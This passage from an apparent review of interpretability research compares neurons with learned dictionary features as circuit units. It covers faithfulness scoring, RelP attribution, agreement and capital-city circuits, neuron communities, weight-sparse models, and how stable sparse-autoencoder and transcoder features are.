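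Neurons use the same stream, so they face the same difficulty, and having so many in use makes it worse. Suppose that n neurons write with equal strength in random directions into a stream of d dimensions, and a later neuron tries to read one of them. The typical interference from the others is about √(n/d) times the signal. With 64 neurons in a stream of 2,560 dimensions, it is 0.16 times the signal. With 2,200 neurons, roughly the fewest that one layer of Gemma 3 4B would need on the figures above, it is 0.93 times, and the signal is nearly lost. A trained network must arrange its output vectors better than this, or its neurons could not work. But a researcher who reads connections off the weights sees all the overlaps, including those between neurons that are never active together. Turner and colleagues note that many of the calculated connections between learned features in Claude 3.5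 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A researcher has to run a model on examples of a given behaviour to find out which connections it uses for that behaviour.

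## Circuit experiments on how few units carry a behaviour

To build a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour, score every unit for its effect on it and keep the highest-scoring units. They can then compare neurons with learned features by checking which kind reproduces the behaviour with fewer units. In 2024, circuits of neurons needed more than ten times as many units as circuits of learned features. By 2026, researchers had closed most of that gap by measuring neurons at a different point in the layer and finding a better way to score them.

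### Faithfulness and completeness

Researchers score the reverse of the faithfulness test too, and call the result completeness. Let m be the measure of the behaviour, such as a difference between two logits. Write m(M) for its average value in the intact model, m(C) with only the circuit C intact, m(M∖C) with only the circuit ablated, and m(∅) with every unit ablated. Then:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

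completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name "completeness" is confusing, since a lower number is better. In the earlier example, where faithfulness was 0.75, m was 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated. If m is still 2 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 2/4, or 0.5. The circuit can produce three quarters of the behaviour by itself, but half of the behaviour survives without it, so other units must be able to produce some of the same behaviour. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, if the ablated units were suppressing the behaviour.

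The scores depend heavily on what replaces an ablated activation. In the agreement experiments below, the replacement is usually the unit's average activation over sentences of the same type. An ablated neuron therefore still carries whatever those sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to determine whether the verb is singular or plural. This helps explain why a few hundred neurons can be enough in these experiments, whereas inneratom-ai found that models need tens or hundreds of thousands per token to predict ordinary text.

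### The case for features in 2024

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used four types of sentence opening, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not the nearer "managers". Each opening had a partner that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

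A unit's exact score is the change in m when the unit is given its activation from the partner sentence. Measuring this takes a separate run for every unit, which is too slow for large dictionaries. Marks and colleagues instead estimated the change by multiplying the difference between the unit's two activations by the slope of m. Because m doesn't change linearly with the activation, they averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations, a method called integrated gradients.

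Fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the behaviour, but hundreds of neurons had to be ablated to do the same.

The comparison was biased against neurons in two ways. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's output or of the residual stream, where the axes have no special role. Their feature circuits could also include error nodes. An error node contains everything that an SAE failed to reconstruct at one position, so it counts as one node even though it is a whole uninterpretable vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

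The circuits that people could read were also much less faithful. For sentences like the one about the athlete, Marks and colleagues annotated an 86-node circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins or ends and help carry the number past it. This is a plausible account of how the model handles agreement, but it covers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

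### Neurons measured before the output matrix

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, building on the same benchmark and code. For each type, they scored units on 300 sentence pairs, then tested the circuit of the k highest-scoring units on 40 new pairs, for a range of values of k. The SAEs came from a public collection and had eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. The circuits could again include error nodes.

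Their first change was to measure neurons before the MLP's output matrix instead of after it. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller. To see why the change can matter so much, suppose one neuron carries whether the subject is singular or plural, and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output matrix spreads the information from that one neuron over all four coordinates, so a circuit measured after the matrix needs all four to restore it fully. In Llama 3.1 8B, an output vector has 4,096 coordinates.

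Circuits made of SAE features were still somewhat smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues eliminated the remaining difference with a different scoring method, RelP (relevance patching), which they developed at the same time as another team.

### How RelP assigns credit

A slope can be a poor measure of how much a unit contributes. For example, when the gate projection in a gated neuron is −1.28, the Swish function outputs −0.28, but its slope is zero. A method that multiplies activations by slopes would therefore attribute no contribution to the earlier units that produced the −1.28.

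RelP avoids this by replacing each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. Swish(z) equals z multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. When z is −1.28, the factor is about 0.22. RelP freezes the factor at that value and treats the function as a straight line with slope 0.22, so it gives −1.28 credit for exactly −0.28. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the divisor in each rescaling step. One drawback is that RelP gives a unit no credit for changing which tokens an attention head attends to.

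Gated neurons need one more rule because they multiply two projections. In the earlier example, the gate projection is 3, the input projection is 2, and the activation is 5.7. If we freeze the Swish factor and multiply each projection by its slope, each gets credit for the full 5.7, for a total of 11.4. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to the activation. Without this "half rule", credit would double each time it passed back through a gated MLP.

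The score of a unit v for a sentence x with partner x′ is then

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (slope of m with respect to v in the linearised model)

This takes one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. Arora and colleagues use the linearised model only to choose the units. They test the finished circuit on the original model, so a poor approximation would make the circuit worse but would not inflate its score.

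With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four sentence types. RelP also slightly improved the circuits made of SAE features from MLP outputs, but not those made of residual-stream features. Neurons were competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B too, and using an SAE four times as wide for the 2B model made little difference.

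Part of the apparent advantage of features therefore came from how researchers scored the units. On a separate benchmark whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, however, RelP did no better than a simpler gradient method; both had an average error of 0.08.

The result shows that neurons can match SAE features as nodes on this task, without any error nodes. The comparison did not include transcoder features, so it gives no ranking of neurons against them. The figure of 200 doesn't cover the complete mechanism, because each test ablates only the kind of unit it compares. In the neuron circuits, for example, the attention layers run as usual.

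Many of the neurons also encode information relevant to the task. When Arora and colleagues inspected a 500-node circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", they found a neuron in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons that matter at the subject tended to be in the middle layers and to encode the noun's number, while those at the last word were in late layers and encoded the verb's number. The neurons' automatic descriptions often missed this information. One neuron takes negative values on plural subjects such as "they", but its stored description for negative activations includes the phrase "direct references to objects or concepts".

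### Counting the connections

A list of neurons doesn't explain how they work together, so Arora and colleagues also scored the edges between them. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much credit passes from each neuron to every later one. The best method counted only direct effects, leaving out paths through other MLP neurons. It reached a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges. They report this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they also put the number of candidates at no more than 500,000, which would make it at least 20%. Either way, each neuron has around 100 outgoing edges on average, which is too many for a person to follow.

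Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, studied connections without choosing a behaviour first. For each neuron in four GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they ranked all earlier neurons and attention outputs by how much their contributions to that neuron vary across text. They measured this variation as the squared overlap between the earlier unit's output vector and the later neuron's input weights, multiplied by the variance of the earlier unit's activation. They kept only the highest-ranked units and replaced the rest with their averages. Keeping 10% largely preserved the neuron's activation, and keeping 5% was usually enough to tell when the neuron would be strongly active.

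A neuron in the 25th layer of GPT-2 XL has about 192,000 inputs from earlier neurons and attention outputs, so even 10% of them is about 19,000. Knittel and Pfister note that most of these are inactive on a given token. If 5% are active, that is about 1,000. They also applied the limits to all neurons at once, which allowed errors to build up from layer to layer, and found that the model's predictions barely changed at moderate levels of sparsity. The experiments show that the retained connections are sufficient, but not that each one is necessary.

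### From Dallas to Austin

Subject-verb agreement needs only one piece of information, the subject's number. Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had traced these steps in a different model in 2025, using an attribution graph built from transcoder features.

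In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total logits of the five likeliest next tokens, apart from 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. They picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| capital | 6 |
| state | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
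| say a capital | 4 |
| say Austin | 3 |

They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "state". The changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin.

Changing the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of a set of 50 similar questions. This is unusual, because Huang and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap generally had to change many neurons to change a fact. It doesn't contradict their results, because the neuron seems to control which kind of answer the model gives, and the model still depends on other neurons to identify Austin as the capital.

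The case is good evidence that neurons can represent intermediate steps in a computation. It is weaker evidence that people can read the whole circuit, since the 23 neurons were chosen for their descriptions and make up only 9% of the 257. Picking a separate multiplier for each group also gave each group several chances to change the answer. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. They also say that their code wastes computing power by computing gradients one after another.

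### How an agreement circuit changes during training

Neurons might be good circuit nodes for subject-verb agreement because training concentrates the behaviour in few of them. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used sentences like "The key to the cabinet" to follow agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and of ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. All the models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, and their accuracy stayed roughly stable afterwards.

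The circuit kept changing during training. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues used RelP to rank the neurons at the subject's position, then found the smallest number of them that passed two tests. Setting these neurons to their average values had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Giving them their values from the partner sentence had to shift the preference at least halfway to that sentence's verb. The number of neurons needed usually fell early in training and levelled off around the midpoint.

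The decline was uneven. Pythia-1B needed about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the number of neurons rose sharply when the loss suddenly jumped. The most important neurons mostly stayed the same. Of the 21 at step 18,000, 18 were still in the circuit at the end. The attention heads changed more. At first, two heads in Pythia-1B's last layer carried the subject's grammatical number to the verb, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important.

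For the finished model, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, the head carries the signal to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb, some of them by making the wrong form more likely. Ablating the circuit removed 78% of the preference for the right verb, and swapping in the partner's values moved the preference 83% of the way to the partner's. With every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, the figures were 83% and 88%.

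The circuit also worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, with scores of 73% and 82%, but it failed on templates with an added adverb. Its 18 neurons aren't directly comparable with the 200 in Llama, because the swap leaves the rest of the model working normally, whereas a faithfulness test ablates all the other neurons. Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand, and they mention other heads and neurons that carry some of the signal. They did not train dictionaries for the checkpoints, so it is unclear whether a circuit of learned features would shrink in the same way.

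### Groups of neurons found without choosing a task

In the agreement and capital experiments, researchers decided in advance what to look for. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together on many different texts. They took ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million from smaller sources chosen for particular behaviours. They scored each neuron at a prompt's last token by multiplying its activation by the slope of the top prediction's log probability with respect to that activation. For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

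Shilov and colleagues then built a graph in which two neurons are connected if they are both among the top five of their layers more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They used an algorithm to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with many strong connections to each other. They ran it at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They treated 17 neurons separately as "always on" because these were among the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

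A community explains a prompt, in a chosen set of layers, if it passes three tests on new text. Each test sets neurons to zero and measures the KL divergence between the model's old and new predictions:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the community and always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
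| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

If a model was certain of its next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means it has fallen to 82%. The third test is needed because some layers hardly matter for a given prompt, and in those layers almost any group of neurons would pass the sufficiency test.

One community of neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested six of these neurons, one in each of six layers, on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, equivalent to the probability of a fully certain prediction falling to 0.7%. Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When they kept only the six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053.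 The model could still complete some common phrases without the six, such as "to give you an example".

The six neurons can largely stand in for one another. On 100 prompts that the community explains, Shilov and colleagues tried every combination of the six, with the other neurons in the six layers still ablated apart from the always-on ones:

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
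| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| the layer 14 neuron and the layer 5 neuron | 0.07 |
| the layer 5 neuron and the layer 12 neuron | about 0.2 |
| the layer 14 neuron alone | 0.68 |
| all but the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
| all but the layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron produces most of the behaviour on its own, yet removing it from the full community changes little. Someone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of them was important. Other communities are less redundant. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

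### What a coverage of 10% means

Across all its communities, the method explained at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer were enough to explain at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

Some prompts will pass by chance, because a prompt counts as explained if any of thousands of communities passes on any subset of its layers. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the communities' sizes and layers the same. In a smaller run with a million prompts, the shuffled communities explained about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. The real communities clearly reflect something about the model, but perhaps a third of the reported coverage could be due to chance.

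Even when a prompt counts as explained, the explanation is partial. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and the test may cover the MLP of just one, at the last token. The other layers and all the attention heads run as usual, as does all processing of earlier tokens. The explanation also relies on the always-on neurons without accounting for what they do.

Most of the behaviours are fairly simple. When a language model sorted the communities from one of the six levels of detail, 42% completed common phrases such as "each other" and 20% suppressed particular words. Grammar made up 3% of the communities but accounted for 15% of the explained prompts, because grammatical rules apply widely. Retrieval and computation, which include a few arithmetic circuits, accounted for 3%.

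Shilov and colleagues warn that a behaviour may rely on few neurons even if their method doesn't detect this. The data may have too few examples, and at each level of detail the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community, even if the neuron has several uses, so 10.3% is not an upper limit. There is no matching figure for learned features. Marks and colleagues automatically built feature circuits for thousands of groups of similar contexts, but left evaluating those circuits as an open problem.

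### Models trained to have small circuits

Researchers can also train a model so that its own units work well as circuit nodes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. Those coordinates also often come to represent recognisable concepts.

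The team tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They ablated nodes by setting them to their average value over all the training text, so unlike in the agreement experiments, the ablated nodes did not carry information about the task's template. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

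The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and uses 9 of the main components' 41 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position, where that second signal determines the closing mark.

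Gao and colleagues used a second circuit to predict when the model would make mistakes. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this error, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score on the examples used to find the circuit.

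*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a smaller unit, the single weight. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable ordinary models, and they had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

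They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one by training "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit had a weaker effect. But each bridge has the form of an SAE, so this method brings back the approximation that working with a model's own units was meant to avoid.

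*Sparse Transformer* describes a model that limits activations instead of weights. The model was trained on simple children's stories and has five layers of 8,192 neurons each, with eight active per layer on any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons preserve 95% of that probability when all the others are set to zero. Some of them respond to words such as "for" and "something", one responds to hunger, and others promote verbs and "eat" itself. On 15 further prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and 14 of the 15 needed no more than 50 neurons to preserve 95% of the probability.

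We can't compare these 12 neurons directly with the 200 in Llama because the model is tiny, each circuit covers one prompt, and faithfulness here is a ratio of probabilities, without a baseline for the fully ablated model. The tests suggest that sparse activations may take fewer extra resources than sparse weights. According to a formula fitted to 35 models, going from 64 active neurons to 8 at the same loss requires an MLP only about 2.3 times as wide.

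Both designs show that a model's own neurons can be good circuit nodes if training is designed to make them so, but they don't show how far ordinary training has the same effect.

### Longer and less templated text

Nearly all of these experiments explain the choice of a single token, often between two candidates and after fewer than a dozen words. Arora and colleagues moved one step away from templates by scoring units without partner sentences, which most real text lacks. In that setting, circuits made of neurons were considerably smaller than those made of the alternative units. But the sentences still came from the agreement benchmark, and the test still compared the two forms of the verb.

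Shilov and colleagues used ordinary text but examined only the last token of each prompt. Their method therefore misses any mechanism in which neurons at one position compute information that neurons at another position use. A model probably relies on many such mechanisms to track a character over several pages, or to determine early in a conversation that it will refuse a request. Explaining either behaviour would require nodes at many positions and the attention heads that connect them.

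No one knows how quickly circuits grow with the length of the behaviour. They could stay manageable if the same few groups of neurons recur, as the "an" community does. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviours in more capable models to be extremely large, even under optimistic assumptions, and think people may need automated tools to understand them. They also think capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case neither neurons nor learned features would give a small circuit.

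## Checks of learned features against the network they describe

A circuit made of learned features explains a network only if the features describe the network and aren't by-products of how researchers trained the dictionary. Many different dictionaries can do well on the training loss, so researchers have looked for by-products by comparing dictionaries with each other and, more recently, with the network's own weights.

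### Features that stay off when they should be on

Splitting a broad feature into narrow ones can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B that has one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". Someone who wants to detect the letter can use both.

Chanin and colleagues also found a related problem, absorption, which is harder to notice. Another Gemma dictionary has a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it hurt the model's ability to name the first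 letter far more than ablating any other feature did. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions a and b, each of length 1 and at right angles, so the activation for "short" is a + b. With one feature for each direction, both must be on, and their strengths add up to 2. If the "short" feature has the direction (a + b)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the loss is lower with the merged direction because the total strength is smaller. "Starts with S" then has to stay off whenever the word is "short".

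Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged them as in the example. The gap in the "starts with S" feature therefore comes from the training objective and is not evidence of how the network represents first letters.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption is particularly worrying when a feature is used as an alarm. A feature that seems to track deception could stay off in some deceptive cases, and checking its strongest examples would not reveal this.

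### Dictionaries of different widths

If SAE dictionaries were converging on a fixed list of true features, a wider dictionary should contain the features of a narrower one, plus others that the narrower one had no room for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

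Leask and colleagues' first test, stitching, adds a feature from a wide dictionary to a narrow one. If the reconstruction error falls, the narrow dictionary lacked some of the information in the new feature. If the error rises, the combined dictionary contains the same information twice, and the new feature should replace its counterparts in the narrow dictionary. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. They treated a GPT-2 feature as new if its similarity to every feature in the narrow dictionary was below 0.7.

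By this rule, 657 of the features in the 1,536-feature dictionary were missing from the 768-feature one. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it is active, the narrow dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's is 0.29 higher. Narrow dictionaries therefore lack some information altogether and describe other things too coarsely.

The second test, the meta-SAE, shows a problem with simply training wider dictionaries, because features in a wide dictionary can themselves be broken down. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a wide dictionary from 2,304 "meta-features", with about four active for each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions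 of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time.

The meta-features closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features. A wide dictionary's features are therefore often combinations of a narrow dictionary's features, as expected from the sparsity penalty. The meta-SAE captured only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is partial.

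Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and suggest choosing the width to suit the task. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore largely the researcher's choice, unlike the number of neurons, which is fixed. The Einstein feature isn't false just because it has parts, since the whole direction can still matter to the network.

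### The error that remains

Even a very wide SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) looks for structure in this error. If the error arises only because the dictionary lacks certain directions, it is the part of the activation along those directions, so one fixed matrix can predict it from the activation. For example, a dictionary containing only the direction (1, 0) rebuilds the activation (3, 4) as (3, 0). The error is (0, 4), and a matrix that keeps only the second coordinate predicts it exactly.

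For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, such matrices predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. Engels and colleagues call the rest nonlinear error, and it doesn't seem to consist of features the SAE has yet to learn. When they trained a new SAE on the nonlinear error, the SAE reconstructed it less well than the predictable part, and the resulting features were harder to interpret. Yet the network uses this part of the activation, since leaving it out raised the loss about as much as expected from its size.

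In the middle layers of Gemma 2, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs with the same number of active features became wider. If that trend continues, widening an SAE will never eliminate this error. Pruning neurons to get a short explanation also introduces error.

### Dictionaries trained from different starting points

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order but with different seeds. It matches each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average similarity is as high as possible, once using encoder weights and once using feature directions. A feature counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

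When sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were trained with different random seeds on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, only 42% of their 32,768 features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. SAEs trained with the older penalty on feature strengths shared more features across seeds than Top-k SAEs did. Longer training also increased the shared fraction, while SAEs with more features shared a smaller fraction of them.

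The features that were not shared were harder to describe on average, but many were still interpretable. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on the detection test, although the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to something else. A good description therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature.

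Disagreement between seeds doesn't prove that the features are made up, either. Suppose a network uses a whole plane, and one dictionary covers it with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees while another uses 60, 180 and 300. Each feature's best match has a similarity of only 0.5, so none counts as shared, but both dictionaries describe the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports evidence of something similar. Stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text, but they reflected low-dimensional structure that reappeared across seeds.

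Neurons pass this test automatically because finding them requires no training. It would be fairer to ask whether learned features match something already in the network.

### Neurons as a ready-made dictionary

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, treated an MLP layer as a dictionary that comes with the network. The activations play the part of feature strengths and the output vectors play the part of directions. To make the neurons as sparse as features, they also tried keeping only the ten most active ones on each token. They then ran a standard set of SAE tests on both. These are the scores for how well a short description predicts when a unit is active, in a middle layer of each model:

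| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Randomly initialised layers | 0.679 | 0.656 |

The ten most active neurons are about as readable as the SAEs' features. The SAEs lead by only 0.01, much less than the gap Paulo and colleagues had measured in the same model families. But the ten neurons captured only 16% of the variance in the Gemma layer's output and 24% in the Llama layer's, compared with 70% and 59% for the SAEs.

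Neurons also did better on a measure of absorption, scoring 0.000 in Gemma while the SAE scored 0.087. This isn't strong evidence for neurons, because randomly initialised layers, which had learned nothing about spelling, scored 0.007.

One of Ye's co-authors then labelled 50 units of each kind from Gemma without knowing where they came from. The annotator found a pattern in 27 of the transcoder features, 18 of the thresholded neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 14 of the unthresholded neurons. Most of the transcoder's lead came from simple patterns such as a single word. With one annotator and 50 units of each kind, small differences between these counts are weak evidence.

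Ye and colleagues also checked whether the transcoder's features matched individual neurons. For 66% of its 16,384 features, no neuron's output vector had a similarity to the feature above 0.3. More than a quarter of the unmatched features they inspected represented a recognisable concept. These features could be simpler parts of what neurons do or artefacts of the transcoder, and this experiment does not show which.

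### Learned features that copy neurons

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, examines this question with stricter matching. A transcoder feature reads from a single encoder direction, but a gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so matching the two first requires finding the single direction to which the neuron responds most.

When the gate projection is large and positive, the activation is roughly the product of the two projections. If the projections are also about equal in size, the activation rises fastest along w_in + w_gate when the input projection is positive, and along w_in − w_gate when it is negative. The approximation is close in the earlier example with projections of 3 and 2. If the two weight vectors are equally long and at right angles, the direction in which the activation actually rises fastest has a similarity of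 0.99 to w_in + w_gate.

A transcoder feature is a neuron feature if its encoder direction and output vector both have a similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7, to those of the same signed neuron. Chance can't produce such matches, because two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional stream have a typical similarity of 0.02, and the best of 20,480 random matches would reach only about 0.09. In most transcoders, neuron features also form a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

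Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neuron features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the second half of the layers, neuron features made up 4–31% of the dictionaries but 14–59% of the active features, because they activate much more often than other features. Their share of active features was above half in seven of the 13 transcoders. With a looser threshold of 0.6, and when measured only at a layer two thirds of the way through each model, the share was between 38% and 83%.

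Neuron features usually behave like their neurons. In a sample of 301 pairs of a feature and its neuron in Gemma 3 4B, each pair was scored by how often the neuron was more strongly active on a token where the feature was on than on one where it was off. The median score was 97.7%, but 29% of the pairs scored below 70%. In layer 22, a typical neuron feature is on about a third as often as its neuron, so it captures only some of the neuron's activations.

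Some features that researchers have used to explain models' behaviour follow single neurons. For example, a model has to track its position in a line of text to predict where the line will break. Of the eight clearest position features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activity of a single neuron. So did most features for arithmetic in a layer of Llama.

### Widening the dictionary

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how many features are stable by training pairs of Top-k transcoders from different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the layer used earlier for the bit counts. A feature recurs if the other transcoder has a feature with a similar encoder direction and a similar output vector.

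| Dictionary width | Recurring features | Neuron features | Features that are both | Activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times as wide only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features. The largest dictionary had about 22,000 of them. More than half of these (11,500) match no single neuron, so the transcoder found more than the layer's neurons, even though the layer has a similar number of signed neurons (20,480).

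The type of dictionary matters even more. Of the 262,000 features in a JumpReLU transcoder, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at most a fifth of the stable features could be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this exception but do not explain it. So their claim that stable features are mostly neuron features holds for Top-k transcoders of moderate width, but not for transcoders in general.

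A further experiment shows how hard it is to recover units even when they certainly exist. New MLPs of the same design were trained to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. At the original width of 10,240 neurons, the copy explained about 98% of the variance in the layer's output, but only 73% of the original neurons had a close match in it. In a copy half as wide, 28% had a match. A model can reproduce a layer's outputs accurately without having all the same neurons, so the lack of a match doesn't show that a unit isn't real.

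### Slopes and starting weights

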